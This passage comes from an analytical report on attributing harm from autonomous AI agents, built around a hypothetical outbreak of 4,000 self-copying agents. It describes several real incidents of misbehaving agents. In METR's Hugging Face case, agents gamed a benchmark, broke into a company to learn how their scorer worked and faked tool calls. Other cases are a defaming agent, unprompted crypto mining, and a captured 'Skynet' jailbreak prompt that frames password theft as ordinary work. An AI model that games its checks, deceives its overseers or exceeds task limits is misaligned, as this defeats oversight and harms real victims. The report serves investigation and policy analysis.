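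The high grades for who acted are less impressive because in most of the cases the developer was running the agents itself and had the logs. Only the blog post case involved an agent deployed in the outside world, and an outbreak would resemble that case more than a company's internal test. Lemieux and Abouzeid also left out incidents in which a human directed the harm, so their set could not include an ordinary crime or a foreign attack.

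Investigators can also remain confident about who acted while changing their minds about why. Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents between July and September, but nobody ever doubted that its models were responsible.

### The example outbreak after a month

A month into an investigation of the 4,000 copies, investigators would probably understand the machines best. Hosting companies could identify the rented servers, and the owners of the hijacked ones could supply logs. The list of machines would never be complete, because copies would keep moving. The first server might also be gone, along with its records.

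Investigators would probably identify the model within days. They could compare the weights from one seized server with published files. If someone had altered the weights, the comparison would take longer, but the original model would probably still be recognisable.

Investigators already know which account started the first copy, but it leads to a victim of identity theft. The launcher's first payment for the account or the IP address they logged in from might be a better lead. After six weeks of silence, though, those records may not exist, and if the launcher stays inactive, there will be no new mistakes to trace. Investigators would probably still not know who the launcher is after a month.

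Investigators would still need to learn who was behind the agents and whether that person worked for somebody else. They could make progress without a name if some of the fraud money left the copies' accounts and went to an outsider. If all of it was spent on servers, the payments would show how the agents survived but not whether anyone had sponsored them.

The order in which these answers arrived would affect the argument over blame. The model's developer is known and could be named in the news within a week, while the person who launched the agents might never be identified. Critics of open weights would therefore have someone to accuse long before the police did, whether or not publishing the weights was the most important cause.

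## Telling a launcher's instructions from goals the agents formed themselves

If the police identified the launcher of the example outbreak, they would still need to find out what that person had told the agents to do. The launcher might have written "keep running, whatever it takes", or might have wanted only a survey of laptop prices and ended up with 4,000 copies they hadn't asked for. The same behaviour could result from an outright order to survive, a goal the model acquired in training, or any of several causes in between.

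### Six causes of the same behaviour

- **Survival ordered outright.** The launcher tells the agent to stay online, find new servers and copy itself.
- **Survival as a means to an ordered task.** The launcher sets some other task, and the agent works out that it can't finish if someone shuts it down. An agent with orders to earn as much as possible by December needs a server until December.
- **A badly specified task.** The launcher leaves out a limit or describes the situation wrongly. "Monitor these prices" has no end date, so an agent that renews its server forever is following the instruction.
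- **Injected text.** An outsider plants text in a web page or an email, and the agent reads it and treats it as an order.
- **Drift.** The agent edits its own memory, or copies pass on altered notes, until its instructions are no longer the ones the launcher wrote.
- **A goal traceable to training.** The model tends to keep itself running across many unrelated tasks, including ones that give it no reason to.

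The three routes to a sovereign agent that Hayum describes in the CNAS study cover the first three causes. An agent that survives only to finish a task should stop once the task is done, while one with a trained tendency to survive would carry on.

Drift can happen without anyone making a decision. Chen and colleagues describe an agent at time t as four parts, A(t) = (Θ, M, T, W): the model's parameters, its memory, its tools and skills, and the workflow that connects them. After a task, the agent's software may propose changes to these parts, choose one and save it, which produces A(t+1). The parameters usually stay fixed after release, but the other three can change every day. A change that helped with one task may guide other tasks for which nobody approved it. In some tests with web-browsing agents and robots, experience from harmless tasks made the agents less safe. Chen and colleagues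 call the repeated choice of useful changes a possible mechanism of drift.

Copying adds a kind of natural selection. Suppose 10 of 100 copies carry a note to renew their server early. If all 10 survive and half of the other copies lose their servers each week, about six of those other 90 are left after four weeks. Most surviving copies then carry the note, though no person or agent tried to spread it.

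### Which causes count as misalignment

Misalignment, broadly defined, is any behaviour that neither the developer nor the launcher intended. A narrower definition includes only unintended behaviour caused by goals or dispositions the model acquired.

| Cause | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Survival ordered outright | No | No |
| Survival as a means to a task | Only if a trained disposition led the agent to use means the launcher would have refused | Yes, if the launcher would have refused them |
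| Badly specified task | Usually not | Yes |
| Injected text | No | Yes, though it is also misuse by whoever planted the text |
| Drift | Only if the model's dispositions steered the changes | Yes |
| Goal traceable to training | Yes, if neither the developer nor the launcher wanted it | Yes |

In *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, the security company Irregular distinguishes the risk that an attacker redirects someone else's agent with injected text from the risk that a misaligned agent decides on its own to attack.

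Whether Anthropic's test incidents count as misalignment depends on the definition. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* explains that Anthropic prescribed no method for the exercise and wrongly stated in the prompt that there was no internet access. The attacks on real systems were misalignment under the broad definition, but under the narrow one they mostly look like the result of faulty setup. A critic could answer that a better-trained model would have noticed that the systems were real.

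### Captured instructions

The most direct evidence is the text the launcher gave the agent, and investigators obtained it in one recent case. The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model on the internet. In the summer of 2026, the operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*.

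The prompt came with about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, copying databases and controlling a botnet. In a directive they called "Skynet" mode, the operators ordered the model to use the tools without asking permission and to keep infecting new targets and installing cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the agent was also supposed to reinfect the same systems. The operators expected commercial models to resist, so they described password theft as ordinary programming work, banned words such as "illegal" from the model's answers and gave the model the role of a devoted companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal.

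The operators told the agent to run on other people's computing power and to keep going without them, which is very close to directly ordering it to survive. Following those instructions isn't misalignment on either definition. If a developer's model obeyed such a prompt, its safeguards would have failed, which is a different problem.

The headlines still disagreed. Help Net Security wrote of "hackers", while Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, named the agent first. Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* opened with recent incidents of AI agents "out of control" and then attributed this one to cybercriminals. The agent was not "rogue" in Dean Ball's sense, because the people responsible for it had approved everything in the prompt.

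However, Symantec's honeypot did not run the attackers' tools (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), so the captured prompt is evidence of what the operators ordered, not of what any agent did.

Captured prompts can also show that an agent was told to be secretive. Between March and May, another security company, Zenity Labs, recorded three operators taking over exposed AI servers. According to Infobae, one of them directed an automated attack at a French auction site and ordered the agent not to name the attack tool in any log. An investigator who saw only the logs might have concluded that the agent had decided on its own to hide the tool's name.

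Finding a launcher's instruction proves much more than failing to find one, because agents can also get orders from an inherited memory, the harness or other agents. Other agents supplied orders in the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that all or nearly all of the agents started with tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Those tasks didn't call for an attack on a company. But the agents then found a shared message board, where other agents gave them requests and assignments that they may have treated as instructions.

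### Logs and edited files

Logs can show whether a person stepped in at the crucial moment. Without them, this is hard to determine, as in the case of the blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer who had rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February 2026 and called the project a "social experiment".

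In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh personally estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He bases this on the timing and style of the writing. The rejected code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed each other too quickly for a human to have researched and written them. The operator's statement also differs in style from the agent's posts, even in the shape of the apostrophes.

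The case for the other possibilities rests mostly on missing records. Shambaugh has no activity logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The operator could have sent messages throughout those 59 hours, and did not come forward for six days. The operator's denial is also unclear, because it includes the words "I did tell it what to say", probably a slip for "did not".

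The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down, not to let anyone intimidate it, and not to be an asshole. It ended with an invitation to update the file as the agent learned who it was. This was a badly specified task if the operator wrote the combative lines, but drift if the agent added them over time. Some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes and others read like AI writing, so Shambaugh suspects that both wrote parts of the file. A dated history of the file would probably settle the question, but the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" first appeared.

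In *Rogue AI is already here*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2026) lists the case first among three incidents that he thinks show rogue AI is no longer hypothetical. But the case is a weak example of an agent forming its own goals, because the agent behaved much as its personality file described.

Investigators of the example outbreak could compare early and late copies in the same way. If only the oldest copies contained the line "keep running", it probably came from the launcher and was lost in copying, while the habits it produced survived in the agents' notes. If only the newest copies contained it, an agent or an outsider added it later. The comparison should cover all four parts in Chen and colleagues' scheme, because two copies with identical prompts may have different memories. The comparison also depends on dates, which an agent that controls its own server could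 change.

### What reasoning traces can and can't tell investigators

METR's conclusion about the motive for the Hugging Face attack rests largely on reasoning traces and on the agents' messages to each other. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. By one estimate, 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that used the wrong method.

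So the agents looked for a way to make a false success look genuine. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. METR judged this a more important motive than stealing answers, since many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had none. OpenAI had never set up transcript checks, so the flags alone would have passed.

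Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in risky experiments like the one Grinbaum describes, so the agents do not appear to have had a general drive to keep running.

The impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for another route, but not why they were willing to attack a company. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in anyway. They reasoned that the research would be useful, and they showed a general inclination to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might explain the inclination, but METR did not investigate training. The tasks and the board also did not determine what every agent did.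 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, quotes an agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

Reasoning traces can mislead in several ways, most of which came up in this investigation. Even if a trace states the agent's real reason, which Grinbaum warns against assuming, it can't show why the agent found that reason persuasive. An agent may write that it should help its peers, but only its training history could show where that inclination came from.

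The rest of the record may be false, since about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the fakes that METR found were small tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train on it. That makes the reasoning somewhat more trustworthy than if the agents had expected someone to grade it.

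The AI agents that METR used to read the transcripts were another source of error. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as some of the attackers, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One of them summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project but didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

Public statements by agents are weaker evidence than traces because a human may have written them. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from humans posing as bots. It is unclear how many of these people typed the posts themselves and how many told an agent what to post. A Moltbook post about wanting to be free is therefore very weak evidence of what agents want. Such posts might still affect agents that read them. According to its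 operator, MJ Rathbun spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent could have picked up some of its attitude there.

### Running the agent again

The best test is to run the agent again without the suspect instruction. Investigators would start the same model in the same harness, with the same tools and the same situation, many times with the line "keep running" and many times without it. They would then change one thing at a time:

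1. If removing the line stops the agents from acquiring servers, the instruction was necessary.
2. If they continue, investigators wipe the memory. If that stops them, the cause was something the agent had stored, such as an inherited order or injected text.
3. If they still continue, investigators move the model to a plain harness and give it unrelated tasks. Persistence across many of those tasks points to training.
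4. Investigators also give the original files to a different model. If it behaves the same way, the files probably matter more than any peculiarity of the first model.

Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for most of the agents in the July attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model, and said that even its own researchers could not use it. METR has since asked for deeper investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The example outbreak would be easier to test because anyone can download its model, so rival laboratories could repeat the test and check each other's results.

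A rerun could also clarify the case of ROME, the Alibaba-affiliated team's agent that mined cryptocurrency without being prompted to. Krueger counts the incident as rogue AI but also writes that "we have no idea why" it happened. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's own paper, describes three systems. ROLL trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, ROCK supplied the closed environments in which it practised, and iFlow CLI was the harness. Even if nobody ordered the mining, the rewards may have favoured it by accident, an environment may not have been fully closed, or the harness may have passed on misleading text.

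If the team kept versions of the model from different stages of training, it could run each one on tasks unrelated to mining and measure how often it mined anyway. A higher rate in later versions would suggest that training had strengthened the tendency. If the behaviour never recurred, the model more likely discovered it by chance while trying things out.

### Why the base rate decides

Reruns show how often each cause produces the behaviour. To work out which cause produced a particular outbreak, investigators also need to know how common each kind of launch was (the base rate).

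Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents acquire servers in 80% of runs when the launcher tells them to survive and in 6% of runs when nobody does. Investigators find an agent that has acquired servers, but its first prompt is lost. If they think both kinds of launch were equally common, the probability that it had the order is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.06) = 0.40 / 0.43 ≈ 93%.

Now suppose that launchers started 50 agents with the order and 10,000 without it. On average, 40 of the first group (80% of 50) and 600 of the second (6% of 10,000) would acquire servers. Of those 640 agents, 600 had no order, so the probability that this one had none is about 94%.

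Both calculations use the same test results. The order makes an agent about 13 times as likely to acquire servers, but in the second calculation agents without the order are 200 times as common, so an agent that acquires servers is more likely to have done so without the order. The two explanations would be equally likely if there were about 667 agents without the order. Most people who launch agents have ordinary work for them, so the real ratio could be much larger than 200 to one.

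The answer also depends heavily on the 6% figure. If the true rate without the order were 0.1%, only 10 of the 10,000 agents would acquire servers, and the order would be 80% likely again. Rates that small are hard to measure. If investigators ran 100 trials without the order and saw no agent acquire a server, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 agents.

The 600 agents with "no order" would include some with badly specified tasks, some that had read injected text and some that had drifted, so "no order" does not mean that the agents formed a goal of their own. Investigators would need separate reruns to tell these cases apart. They also should not treat the 4,000 copies in the example outbreak as 4,000 pieces of evidence, because the calculation counts launches and the copies may all descend from one.

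If investigators recovered the first copy's prompt and it contained the order, they could stop guessing about base rates, as Symantec could with the "Skynet" agent. They would still have to ask whether the agent would have acquired servers without the order. With these numbers, about 3 of the 50 agents that had the order would have done so anyway.

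## Whom people blame when an AI agent does harm

Rerunning an agent under different conditions can take weeks, and by then most people will have decided who was at fault. Psychologists study such decisions by giving volunteers vignettes, short stories in which an AI system does harm, and asking how much blame each party deserves. The answers depend heavily on what the human in the story asked for and on who else the story mentions.

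### Cause, blame, responsibility and liability

In the simplest sense, someone causes a harm if it would not have happened without them. The owner of a hijacked server in the example outbreak helped cause some of the frauds, because the copy on that server needed somewhere to run. Few people would blame the owner, though, because blaming someone means judging that they did wrong and deserve criticism for it.

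Blame differs from responsibility because people can blame the wrong party. A person is responsible for a harm if they ought to answer for it, which usually requires that they could have foreseen and prevented it. A person is liable if the law requires them to pay compensation or accept some other consequence.

People may blame an AI agent for harm, but American law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). An AI system can't be a defendant or compensate a victim, so a court has to trace the harm to a human or a company. In a negligence case, the victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the link between them was close enough to count in law.

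### An AI that hacks bank accounts

The vignettes closest to the example outbreak come from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado. British and American volunteers read that an AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. They scored each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

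The 50 participants in Study 1 judged a case in which a user called Henry Brown asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided by itself to hack the accounts. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and Brown 45. They mentioned intent or foresight in 26% of their explanations for the scores, autonomy in 20% and the breaking of a norm in 18%.

Four more studies changed the story. These are the average blame scores:

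| Study | What happened | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brown ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 | not mentioned |
| 2 | Brown asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | not mentioned |
| 2 | The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | not mentioned |
| 3 | The AI ordered Brown to hack | 87 | 57 | not mentioned |
| 3 | The AI asked for money and Brown chose hacking | 94 | 26 | not mentioned |
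| 4 | Brown ordered the hacking; the developer had ignored its own test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| 4 | The AI chose hacking; the developer had not tested enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| 5 | Brown ordered the hacking; the AI had two parts | 93 | model 48, tool 50 | not mentioned |
| 5 | The AI chose hacking; the AI had two parts | 28 | model 70, tool 79 | not mentioned |

Study 2 had about 160 participants and three versions, each giving the AI more freedom than the last. Most of the blame moved from Brown to the AI when Brown no longer specified the crime. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no difference. In that version, Brown only mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI inferred that money would increase its own influence.

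Participants thought an agent that steals because it wants power was as much to blame as one that steals to complete a task. This result is awkward for anyone who tells the AI agency story, because safety researchers find the first agent much more alarming.

A launcher who wrote only "keep running" resembles the Brown who asked for money, since neither mentioned a crime. If people judged the example outbreak the same way, they would blame the agents more than the launcher for the frauds. They would probably blame the launcher more than the agents if the original prompt turned out to have ordered fraud.

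Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. This makes it possible to compare blame for a human and an AI that did the same thing. A human who chose to hack got a blame score of 94, while an AI that made the same choice got 74. For making the vague request, the human got 50 and the AI got 26. The gaps were wider when the instruction named the crime. The human then got 87 and the AI 57 for giving the order, and the human got 87 and the AI 47 for carrying it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI following orders has little choice, whereas a human could have refused.

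### Adding a developer, or splitting the AI in two

Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer's tests showed that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to outpace competitors. In the other, the developer tested the system too little. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both versions, so a company that avoids testing so as not to learn what its system can do may gain little public sympathy.

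When the AI had chosen to hack, mentioning the developer cut the blame placed on Brown, the user, from 50 to 36, even though the new story also said that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's blame score fell from 74 to 68, which was not a statistically significant change. When Brown had ordered the hacking, his blame did not fall.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story changes people's judgements of the other humans but not of the AI. The evidence is fairly weak, because the drop in the user's blame was only just significant (p = 0.044) and a direct test found no reliable difference between the user's drop and the AI's. The developer was also at fault in both versions, so the study can't show how people would judge a developer that had tested its model carefully. In the example outbreak, nobody yet knows what testing the developer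 did.

In Study 5, the story described the AI as a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, this description reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although participants could give everyone a high score. They also blamed the tool, which is roughly what this report calls the harness, somewhat more than the model. In an outbreak, the launcher might have written the harness while the developer made only the model, but the story did not say who built either part.

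### Studies that found less blame for the machine

Other experiments seem to contradict Study 1. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about "Jarvis", who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company.

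The two results are compatible. In Study 1, the AI chose a crime and the user made a harmless request, so the AI had behaved worse. Stuart and Kneer kept the behaviour the same and changed only who did it. In Study 3, which allowed the same kind of comparison, people also blamed the machine less.

Stuart and Kneer also found that, oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. The favoured explanation is that, once someone is hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. The experiment did not test that explanation. The reversal was also small, and it was not statistically significant in the version where Jarvis did not know about the pollution.

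*The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments in which participants never blamed property more than its owner, but it notes that people often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

More recent work also finds that people hold the human less responsible when the AI has a bigger role. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which an AI had a small, moderate or large part. On a seven-point scale, the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 when the AI's part was small to 3.9 when it was large, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The result is not very surprising, because the stories also stated how much authority the human had kept.

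### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Normally we hold the operator or the manufacturer responsible for what a machine does, because they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning may do something that neither could have predicted or prevented. It then seems unfair to hold either of them responsible, and the machine can't bear responsibility itself.

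Suppose the launcher of the example outbreak wanted a survey of laptop prices, and the developer had tested the model as well as anyone could. If the agents then turned to fraud, it might be that nobody deserved the blame. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* uses the example of pilots, who are not to blame when an autopilot malfunctions. At most they are responsible for handing over control when they should not have, for instance if they knew the autopilot made mistakes in those conditions. By the same reasoning, the launcher might be responsible only for giving an agent a payment account and then ignoring it.

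Carro and Lagnado say their results "run counter" to the responsibility gap, because participants still judged the developer a major cause even when the AI had chosen the crime. But Matthias's argument is about who deserves to answer for a harm, and a survey can only measure whom people hold responsible. The developer in their stories had also been careless, so the stories contained no responsibility gap. A better test would describe a developer and a user who had both taken every reasonable precaution.

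### Whether blaming the AI relieves anyone else

Organisations could also blame their machines to escape criticism. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) gives the example of Stanford Medical Center, whose first list for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 included only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, although it included some administrators and remote workers. The leadership apologised and blamed the mistake on a "very complex" algorithm. *Rethinking personhood and agency* argues that people who treat an AI system as the decision-maker may excuse harmful outcomes in this way.

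Joo tested whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. In the first study, 180 participants read about AI failures based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average they gave 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave more of the responsibility to it and less to the company.

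In another study, some of the 101 participants read about a failure by an AI called Tony, which was described as able to make intentional decisions and fond of playing the guitar. Others read about the same failure by a nameless algorithm. Participants assigned 10% of the responsibility to Tony and 6% to the algorithm. They assigned the company 23% in Tony's case and 29% in the algorithm's.

The company may have received less blame mostly because the shares had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for the AI had to reduce another party's share. In the one study where participants could rate each party separately, giving the AI a personality raised its blame but did not lower the company's. Joo also collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT, so participants may have had quite different ideas from people today about what an AI can do.

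Humanlike wording alone seems to have little effect on whom people blame. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave several hundred Americans articles that described AI in more or less humanlike terms. One version said that nobody understands how models "think", while another referred to the mechanisms behind the models. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms. The wording made no substantial difference to these rankings or to participants' other views, whereas articles warning of catastrophe did change people's views of AI. Headlines about a "hive mind" may therefore matter less than critics fear, although the study measured only the immediate effect of one reading session.

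People can also be blamed for harm an AI does to them. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. In one case, criminals faked a kidnapping with a voice cloned from the victim's TikTok videos, and her husband did not check whether the call was real. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. After learning that the AI could not legally bear any fault, they divided the fault again.

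In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI. When they had to move that blame, the deployer did not always receive all of it. Some went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the calculation.

Small shifts of this kind can be expensive. Suppose the owner of a hijacked server in the example outbreak loses $100,000, and a jury moves five percentage points of fault from the AI to the owner because of a weak password. The owner's compensation falls by $5,000 under the rule of comparative negligence, but falls to nothing under contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim with any fault.

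A third rule, joint and several liability, would help the owner because it lets a victim collect the full damages from any defendant who is partly at fault. The launcher of the example outbreak is missing, so a developer found to be 1% at fault might have to pay the whole sum. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying this rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. However, their jurors judged companies that were running an AI system, and might be more lenient towards a company that had only published the weights.

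### When the first explanation turns out to be wrong

The bank-hacking vignettes began with "Investigations confirmed", so participants knew what the user had asked for, what the AI had decided and, in Study 4, what the developer had failed to do. In an outbreak, all of this would be in dispute. People would have to judge by the first explanation they heard, and whoever gave it might later withdraw it.

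An explanation often continues to influence people after it has been withdrawn, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard experiment. Participants read a series of reports about an event such as a warehouse fire. One group reads that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it, and later that this was false. A second group reads the claim but not the correction, and a third never reads about the liquids. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused explosions during the fire.

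People who saw the correction usually rely on the false cause less than people who did not, but often more than people who never heard the false cause. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, they can keep relying on it even when they remember the correction, and even when someone has warned them that misinformation tends to persist.

One explanation is that people build a mental model of the event and find it hard to remove the cause, because the story no longer makes sense without one. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) point out in *The continued influence effect and situation models* that corrections work better when they supply a different cause, though the original one often keeps some influence.

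After the July attack on Hugging Face, the company's early guess about the attackers' model was fairly easy to correct. When OpenAI came forward, the public learned the right answer at the same time as it learned that the guess was wrong.

The first explanation would be harder to correct in the example outbreak. Suppose the security firm blames a foreign state in the first week and withdraws the claim in the fifth, but cannot say who was responsible. With no other culprit named, many people would probably go on suspecting the foreign state. Others might blame the developer, whose name they already know.

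Whether people keep believing an accusation also depends on who makes or retracts it, and on when they learn how credible that source is. Hey and colleagues gave 435 participants a report that a waterworks had shut down because a company had dumped toxic chemicals, followed by a retraction. The sources were either credible journalists or less credible bloggers. Participants' belief in the accusation persisted more when the accuser was credible and less when the retractor was, but only if they knew about the source before reading the statement. Readers who learn weeks later that the first explanation came from someone with a product to sell may therefore go on believing it.

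*Vaccination against misinformation* reports that "inoculation", which prepares people to resist misinformation before they meet it, reduces the continued influence effect. Investigators could also avoid this effect by saying at the start that they don't know who launched the agents.

The evidence is less clear when the false claim is about a person. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, some studies found that retracted accusations continued to affect people's opinion of the accused, and others did not. One possible reason is that an accusation lasts only if it fits with what else people have heard. If so, an accusation against the person whose stolen identity was used to open the first account in the example outbreak could last even after the police had cleared them, because their name really was on the account.

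## The stories with a human behind them: ordinary crime and prank

In both the crime story and the prank story, a person launched the agents, but for different reasons. The criminal wanted money and accepted that other people would lose theirs. The prankster acted out of curiosity, for art or from ideological conviction, and did not want to hurt anyone.

According to Just Security, a criminal conviction usually requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, at the time of the act. Motive is separate from intent. A prankster who breaks into a computer to make a point still intends to break in, and so can be guilty of a crime.

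### The argument that an outbreak is ordinary crime

Supporters of the crime explanation argue that somebody launched the agents, and that the agents commit fraud and break into computers, which police and courts have dealt with for decades. They accept that AI may make these crimes easier to commit, but see no need for new laws or a theory of the agents' goals.

In the example outbreak, somebody clearly launched the agents, using an account in a stolen name. The stolen name suggests that the launcher expected trouble, but it doesn't show that they wanted money, because a prankster or a spy would also want to stay hidden.

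The offences are mostly familiar too. American prosecutors could charge the hijacking of servers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The act, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, covers attempts and conspiracies and applies to computers abroad if their use affects American commerce. But some of what makes an outbreak alarming may be lawful. Renting a server, running a downloaded model on it and starting a second copy aren't crimes in themselves. If the agents covered their expenses through honest work, prosecutors might have very little to charge.

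The argument's weakest claim is that policing would be enough, because the copies may keep running after police arrest the person who launched them.

### If the launcher is under arrest, or never found

In the earlier case, 120 new copies start each day and defenders delete 100. If the launcher personally starts 30 of the 120, an arrest cuts new copies to 90 a day. The population then shrinks by 10 a day, and the 4,000 copies are gone in 400 days. If the copies start all 120 themselves, the arrest makes no difference.

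The launcher's account has been silent for six weeks and there are still 4,000 copies, which suggests they can keep running without it. Investigators could check this by comparing the number of copies before and after the account went silent. They would also have to rule out a second channel of control, such as a web page that the launcher edits and the copies read.

An arrest could still help, because the launcher may hold the keys to the copies' accounts, know how the copies find one another, or have built in a way to stop them. The court must also order anyone convicted under the CFAA to forfeit the proceeds. Unlike a prison sentence, forfeiture would make it harder for the copies to cover their costs.

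If police never find the person who launched the agent, they may not be able to prove much about anyone else. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines the case of an unknown user, mainly under English law. Without the user or the prompts, nobody can show whether the agent was following orders, which also makes a case against the developer hard to prove. Krook quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who warned that such agents "may end up like space junk: satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten".

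The easiest people to find might be those the agents had hired. Agents can already offer jobs to humans on the platform RentAHuman, and a worker who collects a parcel for an agent may know nothing about the fraud behind it. Under English law, the worker would be guilty of helping only if they knew the essential facts of the crime. But Krook points out that the authorities would have a strong incentive to hold workers responsible if no other humans could be identified. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) raise a similar worry about blaming the nearest human. In their example, prosecutors charged the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

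### Pranks and planned releases

For years, people have launched agents for fun. In April 2023, an anonymous user built ChaosGPT with an open-source program called Auto-GPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted about them on Twitter, but harmed nobody. It depended on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could have cut it off.

Later experiments gave agents more independence. Krook mentions Spore.fun, an evolution experiment on blockchain infrastructure, while discussing agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets and create other agents. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent whose blog attacked a software maintainer, called the project a "social experiment". The project hurt someone, although nobody seems to have been after money.

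Dean Ball reports that some people plan to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, as performance art or from ideology. His report directly supports the idea that someone might start an outbreak on purpose without wanting to cause harm, but the evidence is second-hand. Ball doesn't name these people, and they may never carry out their plans. In Hyperdimensional, he writes that there is a chance such releases will "one day be considered crimes", which suggests he doesn't think they clearly are now.

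Ball also expects many self-sustaining agents to turn to crime, because competition between agents would drive the pay for online freelance work down to subsistence level and crime would sometimes pay better. If he is right, an outbreak that began as a performance could later look like one that began as a fraud scheme. The small frauds in the example outbreak are therefore weak evidence that its launcher was greedy.

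### What the Morris case decided

The closest legal precedent for a prank that got out of hand is *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, onto the early internet. According to the ruling, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from.

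Morris had tried to limit the copying. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if the answer was yes. But defenders could program their computers to give a false yes, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. He badly underestimated how often these checks would happen. An infected machine checked 70 times in an hour, for example, would gain ten extra copies.

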